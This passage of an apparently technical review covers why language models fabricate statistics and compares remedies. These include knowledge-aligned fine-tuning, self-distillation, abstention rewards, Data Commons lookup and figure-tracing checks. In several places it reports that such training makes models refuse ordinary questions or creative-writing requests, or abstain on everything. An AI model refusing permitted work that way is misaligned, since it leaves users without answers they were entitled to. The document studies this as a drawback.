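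In one experiment, researchers gave each model the start of a list that promised more items than exist, such as "The following 25 colors are in the Olympic rings". The rings have five colours, so the model has no correct items for the other twenty places. Small models mostly repeated items they had already listed. Larger ones recalled more correct items but also filled more of the remaining places with new, false ones.

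Ivgi and colleagues then replaced the subjects of other lists with invented names, so that no item could be right. No model abstained, and those with fewer than a billion parameters made up about 15% of the items, while larger ones made up more than 30%.

Like larger size, longer pretraining and instruction tuning reduced repetition and increased hallucination. Instruction-tuned models also tended to end the list earlier. Because both size and tuning increased the share of invented items in this experiment, a small tuned model should not stand out from a large untuned one.

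The result may matter less for statistics than for lists of names. Suppose a user asks for Eastmere's rate of bicycle ownership in each of the last ten years, and the model knows none of them. A small model might write "34.2%" ten times, while a large one might write ten different percentages that rise gradually. Ivgi and colleagues would count nine of the small model's answers as repetitions. But "34.2% in 2016" and "34.2% in 2017" are separate claims, and both are fabricated. The small model has therefore invented as many statistics as the large one, although its answer is easier to recognise as nonsense.

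The set-up also encourages models to make things up, because a heading that specifies 25 items leaves little room to answer "I don't know". Models still hallucinated when the researchers showed them examples of abstaining, but the 4% rate for Gemini 4 Argon suggests that suitable training can now prevent most wrong guesses, at least on short questions with an instruction to abstain.

### How the results fit together

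The studies disagree much less when the three factors from the reference task are considered separately: how likely a model is to answer, how many items it gives per answer, and what share of those items are fabricated.

Model size mostly affects the last factor. Larger models store more facts, so a smaller share of what they state tends to be false, although this did not hold for Llama 2's references. Larger models can also include more items per answer, as they did in both Llama families, and this can cancel the gain.

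Tuning can move the first two factors in either direction, depending on the training examples. Li and Liu's financial examples led a model to put sums of money into nearly every summary, whereas the science-tuned models in SciFactCheck listed fewer references than before tuning. Wee and Baghdadi more than doubled the number of wrong answers from the same 7B model just by changing which questions were labeled "I don't know". "Fine-tuned" is therefore a poor predictor of fabrication unless one knows what behavior the training examples reinforced.

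Which factors matter depends on the task. When a question asks for one statistic, the length of the response hardly matters because the answer needs only one figure. A large general model should usually fabricate less than a small tuned one on such questions, because it is more likely to know the figure, unless the large model's training has made it much more willing to guess. In a five-page market report, the number of figures could matter more than any other factor, and the larger model might well fabricate more of them.

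That prediction comes mostly from references and general facts. Testing it would require giving the same requests for statistics to four models like SciTulu and Tulu 2 and measuring the three factors separately.

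## What lowers the number of fabricated figures

To reduce fabricated figures, a developer can change the training examples, change how the model learns from them, reward the model for abstaining, connect it to a source of statistics, or check its figures before anyone reads them. These remedies act at different steps, so a developer can combine them. Most of the evidence on the first three concerns facts in general, not statistics.

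### Training only on facts the model holds

Fine-tuning on facts that a model doesn't hold can teach it to guess, so one remedy is to remove those facts from the training answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, call this *knowledge-aligned* fine-tuning. They compared several versions of it on 3,468 prompts and answers written by volunteers. Their own main method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

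1. GPT-5 mini splits each training answer into separate claims. Claims that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions, always stay.
2. For each remaining claim, GPT-5 mini writes five questions, and the pretrained model answers each one twice.
3. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

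Suppose a training answer says that 41.3% of Eastmere's households own a bicycle. If the pretrained model answers the five questions with guesses such as 34% and 50%, the claim counts as unknown and the rewritten answer omits it.

For Qwen3-4B, this procedure removed about 21% of the claims that needed stored knowledge and turned 302 answers into refusals. Becker and colleagues then had the tuned models describe 500 varied entities and write 500 biographies. The numbers of false claims below are estimates from the published percentages.

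| Training answers | Entities: true claims | Entities: false claims | Entities: refusals | Biographies: true claims | Biographies: false claims | Biographies: refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 8,059 | 2,460 | 2 | 5,061 | 9,000 | 4 |
| Without low-probability claims | 8,111 | 1,880 | 0 | 5,043 | 6,140 | 3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 6,157 | 1,160 | 55 | 2,561 | 2,000 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite cut false claims in the biographies by 78%, but also cut true claims by half, because the model refused to write one for half of the people. The method in the middle row comes from earlier work by Wu and colleagues (2025) and removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. It reduced false claims by only 24% to 32%, but someone who needs answers might reasonably prefer it because it removed almost no true claims and caused almost no refusals.

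A third approach, training on the pretrained model's own answers, did not help. Those answers can contain the model's own errors.

Becker and colleagues tested whether the unknown claims were the cause by varying their share in the training data while keeping the prompts and the 302 refusals fixed. When every claim that needed knowledge was known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were true. That figure was 39.5% when half were known and 39.1% when none were. Cleaning only half of a training set may therefore bring little benefit.

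The number of refusals in the training set matters too. Reducing it from 302 to 100 lowered Recall Rewrite's refusals in the biography test from 252 to 66 and its share of true claims from 56.2% to 43.9%.

Recall Rewrite also made the model refuse questions that it should have answered. One test mixes ordinary questions with unanswerable ones that mention invented things. The method raised the refusal rate on the unanswerable questions from 51% to 79%, but the published scores imply that it also raised the rate on the ordinary ones from 24% to 47%. The average score on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 69.8 to 68.9, partly because the model refused harmless requests, mostly for creative writing.

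Recall Rewrite raised the share of true claims in biographies from 37.3% to 47.3% on the larger OLMo 3 7B. Preparing the data for the 4B model cost about $44 in GPT-5 mini fees, and the fine-tuning ran on one A100 graphics card.

These results cover all kinds of claims and give no separate rate for figures. The method would probably remove nearly every figure from a company's internal reports, since the pretrained model has learned almost none of them. Removing them is appropriate if the model will answer from memory, but not if it will summarise supplied documents.

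For summaries, the equivalent step is to delete any figure from a training answer that its source text doesn't support. Becker and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Thulke and colleagues in which removing unfaithful training examples made a model more faithful to retrieved texts. But accurate examples can still teach a model to mention operating cash flow every time, so the training set would also need extracts that don't report it, paired with summaries that don't mention it. Li and Liu's published scripts would make this fairly easy to test.

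### Limiting what fine-tuning changes

A developer can also keep the training examples and limit how training on them changes the model. Kaplan and colleagues tested two ways to do this, self-distillation and freezing.

*Self-distillation* starts with one pass through facts the model already knows, so that it learns the form of the task. The developer saves a copy of the model at this point, called the teacher. The model then trains on all the examples, including the unknown facts, with the loss

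loss = L_task + λ × L_distill

L_task is the usual penalty for giving the training answer a low probability. L_distill is a penalty for moving away from the teacher's probabilities:

L_distill = average over tokens of τ² × Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

Here p(v) is the probability the teacher gives token v, q(v) is the probability the model in training gives it, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The weight λ sets how much the second penalty counts. The temperature τ sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison. Kaplan and colleagues used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

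As an example with τ = 1, suppose the teacher gives two possible tokens 90% and 10%. If the new model gives the same probabilities, the penalty is zero. If it has moved to 60% and 40%, the penalty is

0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23

The model can still learn a new fact when the improvement in L_task outweighs this penalty, but the penalty limits other changes.

*Freezing* means leaving some of the parameters unchanged during training. Kaplan and colleagues froze the feed-forward layers and trained the attention layers. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-1.5B after training on equal numbers of known and unknown facts.

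| Method | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 94.8% | 83.4% |
| Self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Standard, with no unknown facts | n/a | 95.8% |

Freezing suits a developer who wants the model to learn a format or style. For example, a bank that wants summaries in its own style doesn't need the model to memorise figures from the examples. Self-distillation suits a developer who needs the model to learn new facts without losing old ones.

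Self-distillation also worked in 7B and 8B models, where it kept accuracy on known facts at about 95%, compared with 85% to 86% for standard fine-tuning. It helped more with facts that the model had answered correctly for only some prompts, where accuracy was 62% to 65% with self-distillation and 45% to 49% without it. Many of the statistics a model has learned are probably in this group.

The advice on freezing is less clear. According to one appendix, training all the attention parameters doesn't prevent forgetting, and only training a single type of attention matrix does. But in the paper's tables, both work about equally well on the 1.5B model. Training a single type is the safer choice, since both parts of the paper support it and it changes fewer parameters.

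With the Alpaca dataset, both methods also kept accuracy on known facts higher than standard fine-tuning did, at 85.2% with self-distillation and 86.0% with attention-only training, against 79.5%. A judge model chose the tuned model's answers over the reference answers 52.3% of the time with self-distillation, 47.2% with attention-only training and 50.5% with standard fine-tuning. That comparison used only 200 instructions, so the difference between self-distillation and standard fine-tuning could easily be noise.

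Self-distillation needs the teacher's probabilities during training, but at 16 bits, a second copy of a 7B model would not fit on a 12 GB graphics card like Li and Liu's. Since the teacher never changes, a developer could calculate its probabilities once and store them. The developer could store probabilities for only the 76 most probable tokens, since Kaplan and colleagues found that comparing those worked as well as comparing all of them.

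Kaplan and colleagues counted only the loss of facts that the model already had, so their results don't show whether either method would stop a model from inventing Eastmere's bicycle statistic.

They also found a possible drawback of training only on well-known facts, which reduced accuracy on weakly held facts from about 15–17% before tuning to 4–5% after. Recall Rewrite may carry less of this risk because it keeps claims that the model recalls only sometimes, but Becker and colleagues did not test this.

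### Rewarding abstention

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach two small models to say "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and an abstention earned r points. An answer with probability p of being right scores 2p − 1 on average, so answering scores more than abstaining only if p is above (1 + r)/2.

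They tested the models on multiple-choice medical questions. The last two columns give the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen3 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
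| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

At r = 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, while Qwen still answered more than half. Their accuracy before training may explain this. Granite got 46.8% right when it had to answer, so always answering would have scored slightly below zero, less than always abstaining at r = 0. Qwen got 67.5% right, so always answering would have scored 0.35, just above the highest reward for abstaining. A small model that knows little may therefore need a different reward from a larger one. The test set had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

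*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason why models come to abstain too much. Its training method samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions always score above average. A model that often fails produces many such groups early in training and can end up abstaining on everything.

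KARL changes the reward for abstaining from question to question. If at least one sampled answer is right, the model loses a point for abstaining, just as it does for a wrong answer. If none is right, it earns a point for abstaining. An early stage also uses a simpler reward on half of the questions, with 1 point for a right answer and 0 otherwise, so that the model doesn't stop answering too soon.

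The table compares methods on Llama 3.1 8B, using general questions that people had typed into Google.

| Method | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong, out of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to abstain if unsure | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 59% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 40.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 60% |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" labels | 24.8% | 56.8% | 18.4% | 43% |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 44% |
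| Fixed reward for abstaining | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 25% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 28% |

KARL gave more right answers than the untrained model and less than a third as many wrong ones. Gao and colleagues describe this as reducing hallucination without losing accuracy. But the same model got 56.3% right when trained with a reward that ignored abstention, so KARL probably still abstains on some questions that the model could have answered.

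Needless refusals were much worse with the "I don't know" labels. On multiple-choice science questions, which were not part of the training, the model trained with those labels abstained 87.8% of the time and answered 10.3% of the questions correctly, while the untrained model answered 81.7% correctly.

Both studies tested numerical answers, but only in mathematics. On school arithmetic problems, the KARL version of Llama was wrong 12.6% of the time and abstained on only 1.3%, so abstention learned from general questions hardly carried over. Granite almost never abstained on harder mathematics problems before training, so there were almost no abstentions for the reward to reinforce, and after training with r = −0.25 it never abstained. Fine-tuning it on some "I don't know" answers before the reward training solved this problem. With a reward of −0.5, wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%,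 though right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

Reinforcement learning takes more computing power than a short round of fine-tuning. Jha and colleagues used LoRA on 2B and 4B models, and each run still took about 24 hours on data-centre graphics cards. Gao and colleagues trained on 19,200 questions and used a 70B model to judge the answers.

Correcting a model's confidence estimates without changing the model takes fewer resources than retraining it. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that as few as 50 examples were enough to correct these estimates for mathematical answers in many settings, including with 8B models.

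*LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) applies a similar correction to numerical estimates. It turns a model's token probabilities into a range of values, then uses a temperature T to widen ranges that are too narrow. Suppose a model estimates a quantity's power of ten and assigns probabilities of 72% to 4, 20% to 5, 6% to 3 and 2% to 6. The smallest set with more than 90% of the probability is 4 and 5. Raising each probability to the power 1/T, with T = 2, and rescaling gives about 50%, 27%, 15% and 8%, so 3 must be added to the set and the range widens from 4–5 to 3–5. Readers are less likely to mistake a guess for a measurement when it is given as "between a thousand and a hundred thousand".

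### Looking up the true value

None of these methods gives a model statistics it lacks. Google's DataGemma project tried to do this in 2024 by connecting models to Data Commons, a public collection of more than 250 billion data points from census bureaus, the United Nations and other bodies. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes two versions.

In one method, the model writes its answer as usual but attaches a question to each statistic. If it writes that 34.2% of Eastmere's households own a bicycle, it adds "What share of households in Eastmere own a bicycle?" Other software turns the question into a database query and shows the result next to the model's own figure. To teach this behaviour, Radhakrishnan and colleagues fine-tuned a 7B and a 27B Gemma model on about 400 answers in which Gemini 1.5 Pro had added such questions to the statistics.

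In the second version, a tuned model turns the user's question into a list of simpler questions for Data Commons. The software fetches the matching tables and puts them in the prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which writes the answer. The first version looks up a figure only after the model has generated one.

For the first version, human evaluators checked the statistics for which Data Commons returned a value, across 101 test queries.

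| | 7B | 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics the model marked | 793 | 407 |
| Statistics with a returned value | 366 | 114 |
| Returned value was right | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own figure was right | 4.9% | 16.7% |

The lookup was far more accurate than the models, but it left most questions unanswered. Radhakrishnan and colleagues say that only 23% to 24% of the questions got a response, though the counts in the table suggest 46% for the 7B model and 28% for the 27B one. Even at the 46% rate, only about 27% of the 7B model's statistics had a correct value beside them (0.577 × 366 ÷ 793).

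These results are among the few on real statistics from tuned models of two sizes. The 7B model stated nearly twice as many statistics as the 27B model, and a larger share of those checked were wrong. If the unchecked statistics were wrong as often as the checked ones, the 7B model gave about 7.5 wrong statistics per query and the 27B model about 3.4. But the 27B model appears to come from a newer generation of Gemma, so size may not explain the whole difference. A wrong statistic may also be a real figure for another year or place rather than a fabricated one.

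DataGemma shows that fine-tuning can reduce the number of fabricated figures that reach a reader, but only if it trains the model to write a query for the true value and the software then replaces or removes the model's own figure. DataGemma displayed both the model's figure and the retrieved one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also noticed that tuning seemed to make the models state more statistics.

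Fetching tables before answering made the answers more accurate. With the 9B question-writing model, 98.6% of 210 statistical claims matched the tables. Gemini without the tables made only 28 statistical claims, and 39% of them were accurate. However, the answers used statistics from Data Commons for only 24% of queries, or 29% with a 27B question-writing model, and only 72% to 76% of the conclusions drawn from the figures were accurate.

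The second version needs a model that can read long prompts, since the average input was 38,000 tokens and the longest was 348,000. A small model might read the tables in these prompts less accurately than Gemini did. Data Commons also has far more detail for the United States than for most other places.

### Tracing each figure to its source

When a model has a source text or table, a program can check its figures afterwards. Suppose a model summarises Eastmere's table, in which bicycle ownership rose from 38.6% in 2019 to 41.3% in 2023 and car ownership fell from 71.2% to 68.9%. It writes:

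"About 41% of households owned a bicycle in 2023, a rise of 7.0% since 2019. Car ownership fell by 2.3 percentage points to 71.2%. Another 12.4% of households owned a scooter."

A plain string match looks for each figure in the table exactly as the summary gives it.

| Figure in the summary | Plain string match | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 41% | Flags it | Correct, rounded from 41.3% |
| 7.0% | Flags it | Correct, (41.3 − 38.6) ÷ 38.6 |
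| 2.3 points | Flags it | Correct, 71.2 − 68.9 |
| 71.2% | Passes it | Wrong, this is the 2019 value |
| 12.4% | Flags it | Fabricated |

A better checker would work in this order:

1. Extract every number with its unit, subject and date, including amounts without a currency sign.
2. Convert units, so that $130,497 million and $130.5 billion can match.
3. Compare values at the precision the summary uses. "41%" should match anything from 40.5% up to 41.5%.
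4. If there is no match, try simple calculations, such as the difference or percentage change between two years.
5. Check that the subject and date also match. This step catches the 71.2%.
6. Flag whatever remains.

The calculations in step 4 need limits because an invented percentage can match a result by chance. A table with 20 figures has 190 pairs, and calculating one difference and two percentage changes for each pair gives 570 results. If these were spread randomly over the 1,000 percentages with one decimal place, an invented percentage would match at least one of them about 43% of the time (1 − 0.999⁵⁷⁰). Comparing only figures for the same subject in different years avoids most of these matches.

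This kind of check needs no training, and an ordinary computer can run the arithmetic. The hardest part is matching subjects and dates in free text, which may require a language model that can make its own mistakes. The check can't help when a model gives a statistic from memory, with no source to compare it against, and it won't catch errors in the source itself.

### Choosing for a 7B model on a small budget

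If the model will work from documents, the training set is probably the best place to start. The developer can remove unsupported figures from the answers and add examples whose documents lack a figure they would usually contain. A program that traces figures to the source documents can remove the unsupported ones before training and check the model's output afterwards. If the model will answer questions about public statistics, spending money on fetching the right table is likely to help more than spending it on teaching the model the figures.

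LoRA or QLoRA on the attention layers, with early stopping, is a reasonable default when the model only needs to learn a style. This recommendation is an extrapolation, because Kaplan and colleagues applied LoRA to all the layers and tested attention-only training separately. Self-distillation is worth the extra work if the model has to learn new facts.

Recall Rewrite is affordable for a model that must answer from memory. 1,000 examples would cost about $13 at Becker and colleagues' prices. The developer should count needless refusals as well as false claims, and could start with fewer refusals in the training set. Reinforcement learning is harder to recommend on a small budget because a badly chosen reward can train the model never to answer.

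Knowledge-aligned training, self-distillation and abstention are expected to reduce fabricated statistics, but the studies of these methods don't report separate results for recalled statistics. They also don't show whether the gains add up when the methods are combined. Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the results don't show whether the methods narrow the gap between small and large models.

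A developer can test the finished model by giving it 100 inputs that lack a figure it usually reports and counting how many answers supply one anyway. A perfect score would still leave some doubt, because a model that fabricates a figure on 3% of such inputs has about a 5% chance of passing all 100 (0.97¹⁰⁰).
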